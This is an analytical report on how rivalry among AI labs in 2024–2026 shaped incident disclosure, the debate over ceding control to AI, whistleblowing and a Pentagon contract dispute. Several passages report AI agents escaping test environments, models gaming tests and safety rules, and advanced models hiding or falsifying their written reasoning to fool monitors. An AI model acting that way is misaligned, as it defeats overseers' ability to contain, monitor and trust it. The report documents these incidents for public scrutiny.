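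A rival's disclosure could affect a lab's conduct in two ways, only one of which depends on competition. Every developer learned from OpenAI's accident that agents could get out of a test environment and that it should check whether its own had. A company that didn't compete for OpenAI's customers would have learned the same thing. Competition also leads people to compare the labs. The first lab to admit an accident looks careless and the third looks much like everyone else, so each admission makes the next one less damaging. A lab that stays silent while the others disclose theirs also runs a growing risk of looking dishonest later.

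Staff probably also made it harder for labs to stay silent. Fortune (2026) reports that the incidents alarmed many researchers inside the labs, and that in a letter that July more than 1,300 employees, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. With that many worried employees, several of whom probably had friends at competing labs, managers could not count on keeping a serious accident secret.

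The accidents did change conduct. According to Business Today, Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and set the engineers to securing its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause some training while they investigated. These were substantial changes, but OpenAI made its changes because of an accident, and it would have had to repair its security even if it had been the only lab in the country.

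The most plausible effect of competition was on how much the labs told the public, and how soon. That has some value, because officials and outside researchers can only respond to accidents they know about. It also fits the prediction that rivalry improves what outsiders can see more readily than the care a lab takes in private. Anthropic's three break-ins had happened during its own safety tests, work that neither recruits nor customers can inspect.

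### The quarrel over handing control to AI

In November 2026 the labs argued about whether people should eventually hand decisions over to AI systems more capable than they are. Altman had hinted at the subject for months. In August he said he worried about people so frightened of AI's risks that they would trade away "a lot of liberty for safety", and SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei.

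On 16 November he went further. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend* (2026) reports him saying that if curing cancer meant living like a labrador, looked after by machines but with no say in the future, that was a terrible sales pitch. Altman and Brockman both said they strongly disagreed with gradually handing over control. On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

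None of these three statements named Anthropic, but Axios made the connection on 25 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, unnamed sources told Axios that some employees close to Amodei had come to agree that humans would and should hand authority over to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had always supported human oversight and that the company trains Claude to preserve it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was common in AI safety circles and that some people who expect a handover don't think it would be good.

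Amodei replied on X the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI "absurd". He wrote that people have defended autocracy for thousands of years by saying it makes faster or better decisions, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He argued that societies should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if the efficiency is real.

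He then accused his critics of confusing whether AI should govern, which he opposes, with whether AI should do particular jobs from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He called his view on the second question mixed. He said automation can save lives but can also put people out of work too quickly, and AI systems that build their successors with too little supervision might improve faster than anyone can control. He argued that other companies' products automate just as much as Anthropic's. He wrote that some AI chief executives were engaged in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

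Some of Amodei's record makes the criticism understandable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an Agence France-Presse story, reports that he told the New York Times in February that he wanted to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders giving orders to humans. Anthropic also told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each new version speeds up work on the next. His distinction can cover most of this, since letting a machine handle an emergency is automating a task, and a prediction is not a recommendation. It is more awkward for him that Anthropic, by handing nearly all of its programming to its own model, has already gone some way toward what he says may need limits.

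His accusation against the others holds up fairly well. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra in November and had itself rated the model "high" for self-improvement, so the company that warned most loudly against a handover was selling a tool that could speed one up. The critics also had political reasons to speak. Yeni Şafak relays that Anthropic's competitors privately worried that talk of ceding control would provoke opposition to the whole industry. The argument peaked in the week after Anthropic's record share sale, when distrust of its chief executive would have been especially useful to rivals.

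Amodei's reply was also partly promotional. He wrote that Anthropic was the only AI company to have risked its future by refusing to let its models control autonomous weapons. In a memo that March, he had attacked OpenAI over its dealings with the government.

One can tell the two kinds of criticism apart by asking what the target could do to satisfy the critic. xAI could publish a system card, and anyone could check whether it had. The critics of a handover didn't ask Anthropic for anything it could do by a given date, and Amodei could only reply that he didn't hold the view. The critics' motives matter less. Barak and Marks worked for companies that stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok, but their complaint still identified a specific omission.

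OpenAI did announce one specific step during the November quarrel. In an essay published on 30 November, five days after Amodei's post, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI would publish how its models' perplexity had improved over time, although competitors could learn from it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. They think perplexity could help define the thresholds at which every lab must prove its safeguards before going further. They also proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Altman admitted on X that this was not "a natural position for me to be excited about", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

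OpenAI gives up some secrecy by publishing perplexity, so the essay is more than a slogan. It is doubtful that Amodei's taunt had anything to do with the decision. Altman and Brockman did not mention him, and five days is a short time to decide to release sensitive data. The reason they gave was that OpenAI's training pause in September had hurt the company competitively and shown the need for common standards. Anthropic or Google could now publish the same measure for their own models, and outsiders could compare the figures, which they cannot do with promises to keep humans in control.

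## Has rivalry made whistleblowing easier or more effective?

A lab's staff know things about its unreleased models and safety work that competitors cannot learn by testing its products. Some have told regulators, journalists or the public about dangers they saw. A rival could help such people by hiring those who expect to lose their jobs for speaking. It could also make complaints about the first lab more believable by treating its own staff better or taking more care. Finally, it could sue the first lab and obtain documents through the court that employees are not free to publish.

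### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this on 17 May (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many people that was probably worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice back to at least 2017 and adds that OpenAI also threatened to make the equity unsellable.

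Secrecy protected the clause from competition, because candidates could not turn OpenAI down over a term that nobody was free to mention. Amodei's argument about hiring depends on candidates telling companies why they turned them down. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI while it was using these agreements and were well placed to expose them, but they may have promised silence too. When OpenAI later released former staff from the agreements, it kept those in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. One person who followed the affair guessed that these were mostly with Anthropic's founders.

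Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his apology beside an extract from Piper's next story. That story drew on company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity.

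On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was freeing a majority of past employees from the ban on criticizing it. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that OpenAI had not said "all" former employees, and that anyone still under the ban could not say so.

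At the end of May, aysja's post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found that few former OpenAI staff had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements. The title refers to how some internet companies used to state on their websites that no government had ever forced them to hand over customer data, then quietly removed the sentence if one did. By the same logic, former staff who would not say they were free to criticise OpenAI were probably not free to do so.

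Piper's reporting and the embarrassment that followed are enough to explain why OpenAI dropped the agreements. No rival exposed them, and nobody at OpenAI gave competition for staff as a reason for dropping them. That competition had not led OpenAI to remove the clause during the roughly seven years it was secret. It may still have hurried the decision once the clause was public. Employees were raising the issue inside the company that week, and recruiters at other labs could have pointed out that an offer of shares is worth less if the employer can cancel them.

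### Anthropic's version

Critics of OpenAI soon turned to Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Nanda, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. He wrote that he had received cash and had no equity to lose, and he thought in hindsight that he had undervalued his freedom to speak. He asked Anthropic to release him after the online discussion started, and it did.

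Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied these clauses to vested equity, a practice he called "highly unusual". He said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this. A critic answered that the wording had been clear, since it plainly forbade people to mention the clause. Anthropic invited former staff with concerns to write to it but did not cancel every agreement. In October 2024, it promised in its revised safety framework that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

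Anthropic would probably not have changed its terms so soon without the scandal at OpenAI. The pressure came from former staff and forum readers who had learned from OpenAI's contracts what to ask about Anthropic's, and OpenAI itself had no part in it. The comparison also helped Anthropic, because McCandlish could point out that his company had never threatened anyone's shares. Anthropic wants to be known for responsibility, so it had good reason to end the practice and gave up little by doing so.

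### The Right to Warn letter and a complaint to the SEC

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- a way to report concerns internally that is verifiably anonymous
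- a culture that lets staff criticise openly
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

The signatures show how little protection current staff felt they had. Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, and Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to people's equity less than two weeks earlier, but current employees could still lose their jobs and any unvested shares.

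The signatories had worked at three competing labs, since Nanda had also been at Anthropic. This made the letter harder to dismiss as a private quarrel with one employer. But it asked the same thing of every company and did not cite any as an example to follow. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline for complaints. Staff may not be able to verify that a hotline set up by their own company keeps them anonymous.

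The letter's last principle is the hardest for a competitive industry to accept. Confidentiality rules protect research that rivals would like to have, whereas a ban on criticism protects only a company's reputation. Closer competition therefore gives labs better reasons to keep confidentiality rules strict, and information about a dangerous model often also reveals how the lab built it. A whistleblower who then joins a competitor can expect to be suspected of sharing research, and perhaps to face a lawsuit like the ones xAI brought over its staff's moves to OpenAI.

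In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. SEC rules bar companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. The SEC seldom says whether it is investigating a company, so outsiders may never learn what it did with the complaint. No competitor had any visible part in the complaint.

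Later events suggest that people who raise concerns while working at a lab still run a risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denied the accusation. The public cannot tell which account is true, and employees deciding whether to speak up will notice that uncertainty either way.

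### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts had reached 100 million people within two days.

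Rivalry had given Coxon recent experience inside two competing companies, which most whistleblowers lack. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere. In his posts, printed at length in Yeniçağ's Turkish report *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

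This comparison made the complaint more credible and more damaging to the idea of a race to the top. Coxon was the kind of recruit Amodei describes, one who chose an employer for its responsible practices, and he concluded within months that the better practices were not enough. He also gained nothing by saying so. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares vest after six. He therefore left with none, ten weeks before the company's record listing. If he had gone to another lab, readers could reasonably have wondered whether the posts pleased his new employer.

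His allegations were fairly limited. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought people used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. He wanted labs to agree on a slower pace, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made easier for American companies. He said a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

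Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. According to Stanciuc, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Researchers of his standing could easily find work elsewhere, which may be part of why he could write this while still employed there. Hirschman's account would predict that, though nothing Hubinger wrote confirms that this was a reason.

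Whistleblowing usually works by revealing something that managers would be ashamed to defend. Coxon's managers had long said that the technology might be catastrophic, and their reason for building it anyway was that someone less careful would do so if they stopped. Competition makes that reason plausible, which let Anthropic's leaders accept most of what Coxon said without accepting that the company should stop.

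Amodei published his essay on slowing the industry four days after the resignation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe the two events in sequence in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* without saying that one caused the other. Amodei had probably already started the essay, since it contains detailed proposals on outside assessors and coordination between companies. Coxon may have led him to publish it sooner, and certainly gave it a larger audience.

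### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported similar doubts among people who had not resigned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had become hard, and sometimes impossible, to contain in tests.

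Some of the reasons were technical. More capable models get better at gaming the tests that labs use to train them, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have relied on monitors that check models' written reasoning, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the monitors.

Some staff wanted to stop releasing the most capable models and keep them for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining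 a recent model to improve security.

In its reply, Anthropic identifies a real weakness in the proposal to keep models inside the labs. Customers and outside testers would see less of what the labs were building, while staff would keep using it, possibly to design the next model. If only one lab held back its models, it would also lose sales to its competitor without slowing that competitor down.

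Mills does not say how many of her sources worked at each company, or whether most were safety researchers, who would be more likely to worry. Her account is still stronger because it covers two rivals. When people at competing companies describe the same problem, the cause is probably the technology or the race between the companies rather than bad management at one lab. Confidentiality rules keep these people from comparing notes in detail, but a reporter who promises anonymity can compare their accounts.

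However, the comparison gives neither company a reason to change, because neither looks better than the other. A worried researcher at OpenAI who reads the article learns that Anthropic has the same difficulty. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading that day, but a newly listed stock can fall for many reasons.

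Politicians responded to the story more directly than competitors did. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees themselves, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

Lawsuits are the only way a competitor has clearly made inside information public. Musk's case against OpenAI revealed the contents of Sutskever's memo about Altman nearly two years after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. They came out only because Musk, who has his own lab, had a grievance and the money to pursue it.

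### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, so these laws offer little help to someone worried about a model whose dangers no law addresses. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test environment and warned a government agency before the attack on Hugging Face.

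California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main exception. It protects staff at frontier developers who report that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he would probably not have qualified, and neither would most of the engineers who build the models.

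Reports under SB 53 go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company, and none of these has to publish them. The act requires the attorney general to issue anonymised yearly summaries starting in 2027. Until then, the absence of a public case is almost no evidence that nobody has used the law.

Congress has been considering wider protection since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists sponsors from both parties, including Schatz and the Republican Josh Hawley. The bill would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports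 that 22 groups support the bill and argues that severance and confidentiality agreements deter staff from going to the government.

The bill would let people file a claim up to six years after retaliation, compared with three years under the law for federal employees, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unlike the SEC's programme, it offers no reward for reporting. Silence can be worth millions of dollars in shares in this industry, and although the bill would stop a company from punishing whistleblowers, it would not compensate them if their stock lost value.

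Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Congressional leaders had not published the final version of the defence bill by 4 December.

Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections but would also override state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Depending on the final wording, it might override parts of SB 53.

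Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report that investors are being misled. Google and Meta staff have long had this protection, and SpaceX and Anthropic staff gained it when their companies listed in 2026. An Anthropic researcher who believed the company had lied to shareholders about its safety work would now have a stronger claim to protection than one at OpenAI, which is still private.

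Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas there would be. A subpoena could do more to help a nervous employee speak out than a rival's job offer, because a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering Congress.

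## Did rival labs support or undercut Anthropic in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government stopped doing business with it. OpenAI supported Anthropic but also took over its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he opposed the same uses as Anthropic, and a day later OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. Many staff and customers objected, and OpenAI announced tighter terms three days after signing.

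### How the dispute began

Anthropic later sued. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, and in July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while those prohibitions were in force.

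In autumn 2025, during discussions about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Every lab that wanted military work therefore faced the same demand, and each lab's answer affected how hard the others could bargain.

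Amodei exchanged draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. He also objected to the law on surveillance, pointing out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that.

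Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon and its partners from working with it. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

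Hegseth's remark about other vendors is the clearest evidence that rivals weakened Anthropic's position, because he used them to argue that Anthropic should give in. But he exaggerated how easily he could replace Claude. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, but Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that Grok was not seen as a full alternative. The Pentagon's threat to compel supply also suggests that it lacked a good substitute.

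### OpenAI steps in

Amodei published his refusal on Thursday 26 February. That evening Altman told OpenAI's staff, in a memo obtained by Axios, that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry". He wrote that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons and wanted people involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He also said he would see whether OpenAI could reach its own deal for classified work, and that he hoped to "help de-escalate things".

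OpenAI was already negotiating with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reports that the talks began on Wednesday 25 February and that OpenAI thought competition law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms. The two labs, which claimed the same limits, therefore bargained separately, and neither could check what the Pentagon had offered the other.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then published a post declaring the company a supply-chain risk and forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. Hours later OpenAI signed what Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* called "the deal that Anthropic wouldn't". Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's deal included much or all of the specific wording Anthropic had rejected, but that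 it was not identical to the deal Anthropic refused.

OpenAI explained its decision the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". OpenAI was defending a competitor's right to do business while telling the public that its own product was safer. It did not make fair treatment of Anthropic a condition of signing, which would have been a much greater sacrifice than asking for it.

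### The two contract positions

Neither company has published its full contract, so the comparison below relies on the clauses OpenAI released, Anthropic's public statements, Lin's findings and Mowshowitz's account, which draws partly on private sources.

| Subject | What Anthropic held out for | What OpenAI signed on 27 February | What OpenAI added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
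| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data the government buys | No bulk analysis of Americans' data | Not mentioned in the published clauses | No deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring with it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Foreign intelligence work allowed under existing rules | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
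| Autonomous weapons | None that act without human involvement, given today's reliability | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Where the model runs | Not a central issue | Only in the cloud | No change |

The two companies differed most on who decides what is acceptable. Anthropic wanted to name two uses that it would not support even if they were legal. OpenAI's February contract mostly prohibited what existing law and policy already prohibited, and left the Pentagon to interpret both. OpenAI said the contract also locked in the current rules, so later changes to the law could not loosen it. Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected this claim.

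The March amendment on surveillance was an improvement, though a disputed one. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, noted that current law lets agencies analyse data they have bought on Americans, so a ban on using it would go beyond the law. He also described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might evade the clause. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the amendment cites, "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so searching purchased records might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something continuous, so a single search for everyone who visited a particular mosque might not count either. Carson co-leads a political group that Anthropic had funded that winter, but anyone can check his argument against the published wording.

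To keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relied more on where the model would run than on its contract. It argued that such a weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought this made little difference because the model would always run in the cloud anyway. Anthropic's own talks had stalled over the Pentagon's offer to keep humans able to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Its lawyers thought that phrase would let officials decide that no override was appropriate. Mowshowitz thinks the two sides had probably settled the weapons wording by the end of the talks.

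OpenAI had the stronger case on technical control. Lin found it undisputed that Claude Gov's monitor only scored prompts for risk, that Anthropic could not see the scores, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Mowshowitz, by contrast, believed that filters could block requests to Claude Gov and that engineers could monitor its use. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would accept a refusal by those filters. According to Mowshowitz, both sides in Anthropic's talks believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build a system that deliberately refused lawful requests.

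The Pentagon may also have given OpenAI something it had denied Anthropic. Mowshowitz's sources told him that in the last hours of the Anthropic talks, the Pentagon was willing to compromise on most points but insisted on analysing large amounts of data about Americans. Three days later it accepted a clause from OpenAI that appears to forbid much of this. Officials may have trusted OpenAI not to read the clause strictly. They may also have needed OpenAI more by then, since they had just banned the only other lab whose model worked on their classified systems. In that case, Anthropic's expulsion improved OpenAI's bargaining position.

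### What rivals' staff did

On 26 February, before OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic had. The staff were trying to build trust between companies whose lawyers thought they couldn't discuss terms with each other. Askell and colleagues thought such trust makes cooperation more likely.

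By Friday 27 February, more than 300 people from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI had signed. By Monday 2 March, the total was nearly 900, with about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. This put far less pressure on OpenAI than the staff revolt of November 2023 had, because the company now employed thousands of people and the signatories did not say they would resign.

Even so, the letter related to something the Pentagon cared about. Axios reports that defence officials were furious about Amodei's public refusal, partly because they thought he was addressing engineers at rival companies. They feared that he would "poison the well" for the Pentagon's dealings with other labs. Their worry suggests that they expected rival labs' staff to have some influence.

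More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, then Alphabet's chief scientist, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case on 9 March. They objected to the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic, arguing that if the Pentagon disliked the company's terms, it could have cancelled the contract and bought from another leading lab. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a record of Anthropic's parallel case in Washington, lists a brief filed there on 13 March by OpenAI and Google employees "in their personal capacities".

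Their employers were more cautious. On 4 March, a trade body whose members include OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia and Apple wrote that it was concerned about the use of the label in "a procurement dispute", but did not name Anthropic (Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026)). The same body joined three others in a brief to the Washington court on 16 March. The court's records for that month show no brief from a rival lab in its own name. Any rival lab could have been given the label next, but the labs also had contracts to win from the official who had imposed it.

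Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than OpenAI had given them. She said her decision was a matter of principle and expressed respect for Altman. Her departure was the clearest individual loss to OpenAI, but she resigned five days after the amendment, so her resignation cannot have caused it.

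Within hours of the OpenAI deal, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safeguards were largely "safety theater". He claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it cared about placating its employees, while Anthropic cared about preventing abuse. The memo leaked on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. If his original accusation was right, OpenAI's staff had some power over their managers, who would otherwise have had no need to placate them.

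### What customers did

The best measurements of the customer reaction come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. It estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI signed, to about four times the previous day's number. The typical daily change over the previous month was about 9%. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday, while Claude's rose by 51%, after rising by 37% on Friday. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

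These percentages show a sudden reaction but not a large one relative to OpenAI's business. Sensor Tower published its percentages without the number of people who left, and a small number that quadruples can still be small. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users worldwide by OpenAI's count. People who deleted the app could also reinstall it later or keep using the website. OpenAI's revenue kept growing quickly through the summer, so any lasting loss is hard to see. Claude was also growing fast for other reasons, including its popularity with programmers, so it is impossible to say how many customers it gained because of the dispute.

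The timing suggests that the reaction affected OpenAI. Altman announced the amendment on Monday evening, after a weekend of uninstalls, public criticism from lawyers and complaints from staff. He conceded that the company should not have rushed, and said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI changed the contract's terms on purchased data and the intelligence agencies, which critics had focused on, but left the terms on autonomous weapons and the general permission unchanged.

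### What the label does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might be open to spying or sabotage. Officials had previously applied it only to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth's original post went much further than the law. Taken literally, it would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, because Nvidia also supplies the military.

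The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. By Amodei's account, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, so contractors could still use Claude for everything else. The Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon found replacements.

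Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm note, explains that companies whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products, report this to the government and stop using them if told to. Whether the rule covers routine office work that supports a contract depends on the case. A cautious contractor can avoid the question by buying another lab's model, so the designation encourages substitution well beyond the Pentagon.

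Anthropic estimated in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but no court has awarded damages. The Pentagon agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the main threat was losing other customers. The damage seems to have been less than the company feared, since revenue kept growing fast and the November share sale went ahead.

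### Two courts, two answers

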